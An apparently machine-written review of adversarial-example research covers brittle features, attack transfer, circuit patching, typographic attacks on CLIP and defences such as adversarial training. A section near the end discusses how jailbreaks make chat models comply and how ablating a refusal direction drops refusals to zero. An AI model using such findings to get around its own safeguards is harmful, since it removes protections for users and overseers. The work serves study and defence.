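In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li and colleagues accept that networks can learn from brittle patterns but question whether this makes the patterns real. The networks in the 2019 experiments all learned from labelled images, and Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways.

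They tested three self-supervised methods, which need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of one image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion to remove noise. Li and colleagues trained networks by each method on robust and non-robust datasets built as in 2019, and then trained a linear probe on the resulting representations to predict the labels. They compared the probe's accuracy with what the same method achieved on the original images:

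relative usefulness = accuracy with the filtered images ÷ accuracy with the original images

For each dataset, they reported the worst result among these three methods and ordinary supervised training.

| | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

With supervised training alone, the non-robust features of Tiny-ImageNet kept a relative usefulness of 0.645. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", which work for one way of learning but not for others.

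The non-robust CIFAR-10 images were still somewhat useful for contrastive learning, with a relative usefulness of 0.433. A contrastive network in another of the paper's tests classified 78.5% of clean images correctly, and 0.433 of that is about 34%, well above the 10% expected from guessing.

A simpler explanation could also account for the drop. A non-robust image looks like a random photograph with a faint perturbation. Supervised training pushes a network to use the perturbation, because it predicts the label. Self-supervised training doesn't use labels, so the network may just learn about the visible photograph, which is useless for predicting them.

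A further experiment by Li and colleagues partly answers this objection. They built a non-robust dataset from a contrastive network, again starting from random photographs. A new contrastive network trained on it reached 41.8% accuracy, while a supervised network reached only 22.2%. So contrastive networks can learn from faint patterns, but these patterns are largely different from the ones supervised networks use.

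Attacks also transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. The separation isn't complete, however. An attack on the full contrastive objective reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified attack that pushed the representation away from its clean value reduced it to 33.2%.

These findings narrow the 2019 claim more than they refute it. Ilyas and colleagues claimed that brittle patterns predict the labels of ordinary photographs, and Li and colleagues found that supervised networks can use the patterns to predict those labels. Their paper compares such patterns to backdoors, which are meaningless marks that someone plants in training images to trigger a chosen label. But the networks in the 2019 experiments did well on ordinary test images, where a network that relied only on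 planted marks would fail because the marks are absent. The new finding is that the training method helps determine which of the available patterns a network learns. Engstrom and colleagues similarly said in 2019 that some predictive patterns might be learnable only by certain architectures.

Experiments on medical images also suggest that the patterns are real but narrow. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five datasets. The new networks averaged 59.2% accuracy per class on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50%). With random targets, some of this accuracy may come from robust features that leaked into the perturbations. When the researchers blurred the test images, added noise or altered them in similar ways, accuracy fell to slightly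 above chance on every dataset except the X-rays.

Networks trained normally on the original slides had the same problem. Their accuracy fell from 88.6% to 24.9% on the altered images, while the accuracy of adversarially trained networks fell from 76.1% to 45.8%. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut.

A pattern that predicts the right label on average will still predict the wrong one for some photographs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features already present in the images.

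### Slightly robust source networks

None of these experiments shows what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They could instead be artefacts of the dataset with no connection to the animal.

To find out, they trained networks on images that had been attacked and relabelled, from which a network should learn only brittle patterns. They then tested these networks on images filtered through a robust network, which should leave only robust patterns. An artefact would be useless on the filtered images, but a real pattern, such as the texture of a nose, might still help.

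With fixed targets, which prevent leakage, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 11% to 14%, compared with 10% for guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet it was 22% to 24%, about twice the chance level. But Crawford and colleagues later found signs that images filtered in this way still contain brittle patterns, which could also explain the result. If the nose hypothesis is right, an attack on part of a nose would probably disturb the units that recognise noses rather than simply bypass them.

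Their hypothesis also led them to predict that attacks would transfer better to other networks if they were built on a network trained to resist tiny perturbations. A dog's nose has many small patterns, and two ordinary networks may learn different ones. A network trained to resist tiny perturbations should rely more on the patterns that networks have in common.

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon confirmed this on ImageNet. They used a perturbation budget of 16/255 to attack ResNet50s that had received different amounts of adversarial training, then counted how often other networks classified the resulting images as the attacker's target class.

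| Length of perturbations in the source's training | VGG16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A perturbation of length 0.1, spread over an ImageNet picture, changes each pixel value by only about 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 255. Yet training against perturbations this small almost doubled the success rate on VGG16 and raised it more than eightfold on the vision transformer. With much more adversarial training, transfer to ordinary networks got worse again. Springer and colleagues think that a very robust network ignores many of the brittle patterns that ordinary networks use, so attacks on it don't alter those patterns.

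The CLIP column qualifies the finding that attacks seldom transfer between training methods. CLIP learned from captions rather than ImageNet's labels. Attacks made using an ordinary ResNet50 almost never worked on it, but more than a quarter of those made using a slightly robust ResNet50 did. Whether an attack transfers may therefore depend on which network the attacker started from, so failure to transfer is weak evidence that the attack exploits a defect of one model.

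Springer and colleagues also tested whether transferred attacks change the representation in the second network. They perturbed one photograph until the source network represented it almost the same way as another photograph, then measured how similar the two photographs' representations were in other networks. With an ordinary source network, the average cosine similarity was 0.28 in a second ResNet50 and 0.07 in the vision transformer. With a source network trained against perturbations of length 0.5, the averages rose to 0.51 and 0.21. They infer that when an attack on an ordinary network transfers, it probably does so through a few very vulnerable features and leaves the second network's representation mostly unchanged. This evidence is indirect because the attacks were designed to match a representation, not to produce a particular label.

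### Class regions with too many dimensions

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the region of all possible images a network would confidently classify as a cat is so vast that every image, including every photograph of a dog, lies close to it. This may be a cause of adversarial examples that is neither a pattern in the data nor a quirk of one network.

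For an input with D numbers between 0 and 1, they define the region of class c as

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to the class. To sample the region, they start from an image of pure random noise and follow the gradient that raises this probability until it passes 0.9. They then estimate the number of dimensions over which the samples spread, in two ways.

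The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the samples' principal directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three equal variances give 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5, because most of the spread is in one direction.

The other estimate compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the next nearest. In d dimensions, the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller exceeds m with probability m⁻ᵈ. The median ratio is therefore 2 on a line and about 1.04 in 20 dimensions. This method needs an enormous number of samples when there are many dimensions, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results as lower bounds.

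| | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class region, ordinary network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Class region, most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class. CLIP's regions were similar in size, and the region for a string of gibberish was as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

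Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had class regions that had fewer dimensions and were further from random images. Most samples from these regions looked like noise, even for fairly robust networks. Only the most robust networks produced some recognisable animals, and only for the classes whose regions had the fewest dimensions. In one network, these classes were horse, dog and deer, with participation ratios (a measure of dimension) of 140, 133 and 80.

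A simple model explains why dimensions should matter. Suppose the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with its centre at a random point. In each of the D − d directions in which it has no extent, a random image differs from it by the gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1, and the average square of that gap is 1/6. The expected squared distance is therefore about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

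where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. For CIFAR-10, a 20-dimensional region gives a first term of about 509, and a 3,060-dimensional region gives 2. In simulations with ellipsoids of a suitable size, the total fell from about 500 to about 50.

But even a squared distance of 50 is much further than an attacker can go. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 moves an image by a squared distance of only about 3. So in this model, a region can have nearly all the dimensions and still be out of the attacker's reach, depending on its size and shape. The distances measured for the least robust real networks, however, approached zero.

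The way the samples are made also makes the correlation hard to interpret. Every sample starts as noise that varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a small change is enough to reach the region, the samples stay near their starting points and keep that spread. The region's nearness would then push the participation ratio close to 3,072, whereas Salvatore and colleagues argue that the region's high dimension is what makes it near. The threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to test images they classify correctly, so a 90% threshold is much stricter for them than for ordinary networks, which often exceed 95%.

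The comparison with people is also slightly uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues measured the human concept from actual photographs, not from every image that a person would accept as a cat. People still see a cat in a photograph with faint noise on every pixel, and such images vary slightly in all 3,072 directions. However one counts dimensions, though, the networks' confidence in images of pure noise is a real difference from human vision.

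Salvatore and colleagues think that non-robust features can't be the whole explanation, because robust networks shrink the entire region of images they assign to a class rather than just ignoring certain patterns. The two accounts are compatible, since a network that learns to ignore thousands of faint patterns would also classify fewer images as cats. Large regions might also explain why Nakkiran's attack succeeded so often. If many different perturbations make a network classify an image as a plane, some of them probably don't work on ten other networks. Large regions explain less about why ordinary attacks transfer, because two networks can have equally large regions in different places.

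## Which internal changes cause the error?

An attack on the dog photograph changes activations in every layer, and many of those changes may not contribute to the answer "cat". Probes, path weights and similarity scores show what changed, but not which changes caused the error. To find the causes, researchers have to intervene by changing some activations while the network runs and checking whether the answer changes too.

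### What restoring each part would show

Patching clean activations into the attacked run tests whether the error depends on a particular change, and patching attacked activations into the clean run tests whether that change is enough to cause it. The two results can differ. Suppose an attack disturbs two parts of the network, and either disturbance alone would produce the wrong label "cat". Patching either one into the clean run causes the error, but repairing only one in the attacked run does not remove it.

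Ablation needs no second run. It sets a component's output to zero or to its average, or removes one direction from a layer's activations. For a direction v of length 1, the activations h become

h − (h · v) v

so that nothing along v remains. Ablation also removes whatever the component contributed on the clean photograph, so it can break a network for reasons unrelated to the attack.

The explanations of adversarial examples predict different results when researchers restore parts of the attacked run to their clean values.

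| Restored part | Corrupted representation | Computational shortcut | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few features of the dog, such as its ears | "Dog" returns if these features carry most of the damage | No change, because they were nearly intact | Little change, because many features share the damage |
| Every activation in a layer | "Dog" returns | "Dog" returns | "Dog" returns |
| The connections that form the suspected bypass | Little change | "Dog" returns | Little change |

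Restoring a whole layer gives the same result whichever view is correct, so researchers can distinguish the views only by restoring part of the layer. The table has no column for the data-shortcut view because a brittle pattern could reach the output either through the usual processing or by bypassing it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, gives several reasons why a failed patch doesn't rule a component out. The clean value may not fit the attacked context, another circuit may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on a combination of directions. A successful patch also doesn't prove that the component is the only cause.

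Patching can also create activations that the network never produces by itself. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score chatbots' answers, checks for this. The check is based on *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), which found that some large patching effects come from circuits that ordinary inputs never activate. The risk seems especially high with adversarial examples, because a patched run combines clean activations with attacked ones that may already be unusual.

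### Hundreds of changed features

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, a model that passes the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model. To change what the model described, they picked 50 random pairs of ImageNet classes, averaged the language model's activations over images of each class, and added the difference between the averages at the image positions. The model then described the second class when it saw the first. Given a picture of hay bales on a farm and steered towards "pizza", it described a picnic. A combination of only 20 sparse autoencoder features produced most of this effect.

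In an appendix, they used PGD to make the model name a different class, hoping that a few autoencoder features would explain the attack. But hundreds of features usually changed, and those that changed most seemed random, with no clear link to the target class. A perturbation that worked with one prompt also often failed with another.

This fits the superposition account, in which attacks add up many small false activations. It fits less well with the idea that an attack gives a picture the normal representation of its target class, since imitating that representation took only about 20 features. However, Rajaram and colleagues described the changes without reversing any of them or comparing them with the effect of random noise. Some of the changes probably had no influence on the answer. The model's descriptions stayed coherent when the researchers set all the image positions to zero after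 layer 12, which they take to mean that the model no longer uses those positions, and three of their five autoencoders read later layers (16, 20 and 24).

If hundreds of features do share the effect, testing them one at a time will fail. Suppose "dog" leads "cat" by 2 points, and an attack changes 300 features, each of which lowers the lead by 0.01. The lead falls to −1. Restoring three features raises it only to −0.97, and "dog" leads again only after more than 100 have been restored. Wagle and colleagues tried to reverse jailbreaks by removing three features, and their failed attempt has this problem. A better test would restore larger and larger groups and record the lead each time. It should also rank features by their effect on the output, not by how far their activations moved.

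The autoencoder is another source of uncertainty because it learns its features from ordinary inputs and may have no feature for a direction that only attacks use. In that case, it would either leave the direction out or represent it as a mixture of unrelated features, which could explain why the changes looked random.

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder's reconstruction of a layer's activations omits the effect of an attack. They took 10,000 images that a CLIP model classified correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 0.02, or about 5/255, so that the model misclassified them. They then replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. If the reconstruction had omitted the attack's effect, accuracy should have recovered.

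| Accuracy with the reconstruction | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked images | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |

Accuracy hardly recovered, so the attack seems to have survived the reconstruction. In the earlier layers, if the autoencoder rewrote only the class token, the attack could have bypassed it through the vectors for individual image patches. That can't explain the result at layer 11, the last layer, because CLIP then uses only the class token. Most of the attack's effect there must have passed through the autoencoder's features, although the drop in accuracy on clean images shows that the reconstruction also lost useful content. Stevinson and colleagues call this work preliminary, and they did not test which features carried the effect.

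Even if an autoencoder reconstructs activations well, its features may not mean much. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) cites evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn substantially different features. It also cites a study in which small changes to a language model's input altered the autoencoder's features while barely changing the model's own activations. Some of the hundreds of changes in LLaVA-NeXT could therefore be due to the autoencoder's fragility.

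### Misleading text in images

Interventions have worked much better against a different kind of attack. Writing the word "tiger" on a photograph of something else can make CLIP label it "tiger". In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for the connections this attack uses in a vision transformer from the CLIP family.

They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges carry each node's output to later nodes. For each of 13 attack words, they ran the model on photographs with and without the text. Then, edge by edge, they replaced the signal with the one from the version without text. If the score for the attack word barely changed, they left the edge out of the circuit.

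For each component in the resulting circuit, they scaled the outputs to the same length and calculated the average difference between those with and without the text. This gave a direction aligned with the attack. When the model processed a new image, they subtracted the part of the component's output that pointed in this direction. The table gives the results for suppression strong enough to cut the attack's success by about 90%.

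| | Large text | Small text | Text in a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, before | 39.1% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| Attack success, after | 2.8% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Accuracy on images with text, before | 34.7% | 34.7% | 34.4% |
| Accuracy on images with text, after | 50.0% | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Accuracy on clean images, before | 57.0% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Accuracy on clean images, after | 55.8% | 55.7% | 49.9% |

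Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect, so the result is good causal evidence that the attack acts through the components they found. It doesn't distinguish features from routes, though, because Żukowska and colleagues chose where to intervene by testing connections but then changed activations.

The circuit may also be the one CLIP normally uses to read text. *Dyslexify* (2025), which defends CLIP by switching off a set of attention heads, found that probes could suddenly decode the text from the class token in the second half of the layers, but Żukowska and colleagues blocked the attack in early layers. Both findings make sense if early layers recognise the writing at the patches where it appears and later attention heads copy it to the class token.

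Visible text is easier to suppress than an imperceptible perturbation. A word is ordinary, readable image content, and CLIP has probably learned to use it because the words in a picture often match its caption. The same word has a similar effect on many photographs, so averaging the differences leaves a clear direction. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports a successful defence against written words using autoencoder features. PGD, by contrast, computes a new perturbation for each image, and the changes may largely cancel when averaged. Universal perturbations, which are the same for every image, would be a useful intermediate test of this method.

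Żukowska and colleagues also found that circuits extracted for the same class from different sets of images overlapped by only 60% to 80%. They suggest that several partly overlapping circuits can perform the same function. An attack could therefore succeed through one circuit after researchers have blocked another.

### Fewer features, but not always a smaller circuit

Some measurements of superposition suggest that adversarial training makes a network's representations simpler, so one might expect its circuits to shrink too. Elimadi tested whether circuits shrink in GPT-2 Small, an older 12-layer language model. He continued training two copies on the same billion tokens of text, one normally and one against attacks on the vectors that represent its input tokens. A ten-step attack raised the ordinary copy's loss by 1.64 and the robust copy's by 0.36.

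He compared the ordinary and robust copies on the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Both chose the right name more than 99% of the time. At the relevant positions in these prompts, 1,612 autoencoder features were active in the ordinary copy and 1,196 (26% fewer) in the robust one. The autoencoder also reconstructed the robust copy's activations slightly more accurately.

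Elimadi then measured how many of the model's 32,491 connections a circuit needs to reproduce the behaviour. He ranked the connections by their estimated effect and kept the top k. All the others carried signals from a version of the prompt with the two names swapped. The circuit's faithfulness is

F(k) = [ Y(circuit) − Y(swapped) ] ÷ [ Y(original) − Y(swapped) ]

where Y is the model's preference for the correct name over the other one. Suppose Y is 3 on the original prompt and −3 after the swap. A circuit that produces 2.1 has a faithfulness of 5.1 ÷ 6, or 85%.

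| Faithfulness reached | Connections, ordinary copy | Connections, robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

To explain 70% of the behaviour, the robust copy's circuit needed more connections than the other copy's. It needed the same number at 85% and far fewer from 90% upwards. Which copy has the smaller circuit therefore depends on how much of the behaviour the circuit has to explain. Elimadi does not regard a subgraph that explains less than 85% as a faithful circuit.

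A model can use fewer features without using fewer connections, so evidence about the number of one is weak evidence about the number of the other. For example, if 50 attention heads each add a little to one feature, that feature involves 50 connections. But if one head writes 50 features that a single later component uses, one connection carries all 50.

The sizes are approximate because Elimadi tried only 16 values of k, most about twice the previous one. The ordinary copy had already reached 89% with 2,000 connections, and the robust copy fell from 97% with 2,000 to 92% with 4,000. The robust copy's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in three other robust models that passed his checks and in a pair trained on different text. The reversal at 70% was less consistent, since the robust copy in that second pair needed fewer connections at 70% too.

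The study measured circuits only on ordinary sentences, so it doesn't show what an attack changes. Researchers would need to find the circuits again on adversarial sentences to learn whether the robust copy has lost a vulnerable route or its normal processing has only become easier to isolate.

### Does a model that complies still represent a request as harmful?

Jailbreaks raise the same question of whether the right content is missing or unused. When a chatbot answers a harmful request, it may have failed to represent the request as harmful, or it may have represented the harm but still not refused. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for separate signals of harmfulness and refusal.

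They compared the model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed tokens that a chat program adds after it. At the first position, activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the second, they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. Activations for harmless requests that the model wrongly refused resembled those for answered harmless requests at the first position and refused harmful requests at the second. The activations therefore tracked harmfulness at the first position and the model's decision to answer or refuse at the second.

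Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from these groups. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one to a harmless request could make the model refuse. To distinguish their effects, the researchers asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

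In a comment on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader asked whether answering "No" to this question counts as refusing. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction mainly triggers words that mean refusal, depending on the context. But "No" is such a word, so the direction might have produced that answer regardless of what the model had represented about harm. The change to "Certainly" is therefore stronger evidence than the "No" answer.

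Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low overall for jailbreaks, but the harmfulness signal remained high for some types. A classifier based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 detected 75% of the jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. So the model often complied even though its activations still represented the request as harmful.

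Later work supports this separation but finds exceptions. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested 12 small models, including some from which other people had removed the refusal direction. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts separated new harmful prompts from harmless ones with an average AUC of 0.982. Removing refusal changed the AUC by no more than 0.003. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal signals were also partly distinct over longer conversations.

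*HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) compared three types of successful jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B. In the first, the refusal signal fell and the harmfulness signal remained, as Zhao and colleagues had found. In the second, the harmfulness signal fell but the refusal signal was active, and in the third both fell. The second type is hard to explain if the refusal signal alone determines whether the model refuses. The separation between the two signals also depended on depth, with their directions closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27.

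While the model wrote its answer, the harmfulness signal returned strongly for the first two types and more weakly for the third. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it produces it, even if it had not recognised the request as harmful. The returning signal does not show that the model had represented the original request correctly, because it may come from the harmful text in the reply.

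A direction that predicts harm may also reflect something else. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, and the last token explained the harm direction's readings in 71 of 75 training runs. Llorente-Saguer avoided the most obvious form of this problem by removing final punctuation, but found that two ways of reading activations from the same layer gave harm directions 73° apart, even though both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. A large angle alone therefore doesn't prove that a "harmfulness" direction and a "refusal" direction represent different concepts.

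Patching gives more direct evidence about what refusal uses. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) took 42 pairs of matched requests to OLMo-3 and copied larger and larger parts of the activations that represent moral content from one request to the other. The effect on the model's moral judgement kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction could produce. Ablating the refusal direction reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero and the moral judgement score only from 0.75 to 0.73.

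In OLMo-3, then, the same content can affect one output and have little effect on another. This resembles the rerouting view, in which information is present but unused. However, the requests were not jailbreaks, so the experiment shows how refusal normally works, not what an attack changes. The result also comes from one model, and a similar test on Llama suggested that Llama's refusals do depend on broad moral content.

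### Holding the routes fixed

None of these interventions changes features while keeping routes fixed and then changes routes while keeping features fixed. To illustrate the difference, suppose an attention head multiplies its attention score by the activation of a dog feature and passes on the result, and the network outputs "dog" if the result is at least 1. On the clean photograph, the score is 0.8 and the activation is 2, so the head passes on 1.6. Three different attacks could each cause an error.

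| | Attack on the route | Attack on the feature | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked run | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Clean feature, attacked route | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 |
| Attacked feature, clean route | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

For a real network, researchers would record the routes used for the clean and attacked photographs, meaning the attention scores and which units are on. They would then run the attacked photograph with the clean routes and the clean photograph with the attacked routes. If the first run gave the correct label, "dog", and the second gave the wrong one, "cat", the changed routes would be responsible. The opposite results would mean that the changed features were responsible. The researchers would have to repeat the test layer by layer to find out which changed first. They would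 also need to try routes recorded from images with random noise, because combining one image with another's routes might cause errors by itself.

Sabour and colleagues came close to doing half of this in 2016, when they attacked a linear approximation of their image network. The network was built mostly from on-off units, so the approximation amounted to keeping each unit on or off as it was for the clean photograph. The attack tried to copy the whole representation of a guide photograph, but under this constraint it never got far towards it, so changes in which units are on seem essential to that attack. An attack that only has to change the label might succeed without them.

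## What each view implies for defence, and how the defences fared

If an attack on the dog photograph flips a brittle pattern, the obvious remedy is adversarial training, which teaches the network to ignore such patterns. If the attack distorts the representation, it might help to clean up the activations or make them harder to change. If superposition makes the network vulnerable, giving features more room may help, and if the attack reroutes the computation, a defence could monitor which paths the computation takes. So far, only adversarial training has held up well under serious attack.

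First reports of a new defence are often too optimistic, because researchers test it with attacks that it happens to obstruct. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack and ran it on published defences. Accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 of 49 cases and by more than 30 points in eight.

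RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack. But AutoAttack tests every defence in the same way, and an adaptive attack, designed for a particular defence, can lower its accuracy much further. The leaderboard therefore also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced against each defence, and ranks the defences by that figure.

### Training the network to ignore brittle patterns

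Adversarial training solves its min-max problem approximately, one batch of images at a time. PGD attacks the batch, and a gradient step updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. PGD then uses the updated network to attack the next batch.

In the earlier example with a texture score and a shape score, this shifts weight towards the shape score, which is much more robust to attack. Filtering the brittle patterns out of the training images is more direct, but most of the robustness it produced disappeared under stronger attacks.

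Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step that searches for adversarial examples with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved slowly. RobustBench lists a network trained by the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues at 44.0% under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The best network on the leaderboard in April 2026, which Bartoldson and colleagues had trained with 300 million synthetic images, reached 73.7%. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues report 75.0% robust accuracy and 95.8% clean accuracy for a network that is not on the leaderboard.

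ImageNet researchers usually allow the attacker only 4/255. Under that limit, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 11.4 points above the previous record. They trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken pictures with a one-step attack, then trained briefly on larger pictures with a three-step attack.

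The network's robustness extended beyond the kind of attack used in training, which capped the change to each pixel value. It beat earlier networks trained in the same way by about 14 points when attacks instead had a limit on the perturbation's overall length, and by about 13 points when the limit was on the sum of the changes.

### How far more computing power could go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the results to a formula:

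loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E is the loss that remains however large they become. B and E both depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. Even with perfectly realistic images, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%.

Getting there would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. The record network used a little over 10²¹, about a billionth as many. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates so far, and it assumes that the kind of network and training method stay the same. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that further progress needs better algorithms and architectures, not just more computing power.

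They also tested people on attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90% too, because about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label. One picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to the people tested.

Attacked images whose original labels no longer fit are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The network gets about 26% of attacked images wrong. If these include all the images with outdated labels, those images account for more than a third of its apparent errors. The human study was small, so this share is only a rough estimate.

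Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations fooled people more easily when they were generated using a robust network. The brittle-pattern view predicts this, because once a network ignores patterns that people can't see, an attacker has to change visible ones.

### The cost in clean accuracy

A network that stops using predictive patterns should also do worse on ordinary photographs. Bunzel (2026) measured this drop in *VanillaBench* by comparing 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives the average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for the three sets of networks trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

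| | Compared with a similar architecture | Compared with the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The comparison with similar architectures is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, although about half of the matches are to a related design and not the same one. Some of the robust networks also had extra training images that their ordinary counterparts lacked, so the true reduction may be larger. However, the averages include old networks, so they may overstate the reduction for recent ones. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024.

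Designers can partly choose how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, a common version of adversarial training, minimises the loss on clean images plus β times a penalty for any change in the output under attack. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 71%.

Wu and colleagues also varied the share of synthetic images in the training data. A vision transformer trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images reached 77.2% accuracy on clean images and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. With 90% synthetic images, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. Clean and robust accuracy rose together, so much of the apparent trade-off between them came from a shortage of data.

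Vision transformers need a lot of data even without attacks, which probably exaggerates the effect. Still, the result fits the caution of Ilyas and colleagues that a robust network need not lose accuracy, and fits less well with the idea that robust networks lose accuracy simply because they ignore useful patterns.

### Cleaning or stabilising the representation

Xie and colleagues had found that networks show activity in irrelevant parts of attacked images, so they added blocks that smooth the network's feature maps. Each block replaces the activation at every position with an average over positions that look similar, which weakens isolated false activations. They also trained these networks adversarially, so we can't tell from the finished network's robustness alone how much the smoothing contributed.

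Other defences clean the image before it reaches the network. *NADD* (2026) uses diffusion purification, which adds random noise to drown out the perturbation and then removes the noise with an image generator. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, it did better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under a version of PGD that averages the gradient over many random draws.

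The PGD result is the more informative of the two because the averaged attack suits a defence that behaves randomly. The vote among layers, another defence that randomly changes the input, had also looked strong under AutoAttack but failed against an adaptive attack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) broke it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, and wrote that, apart from defences based on adversarial training, those tested only by experiment "all end up broken without exception".

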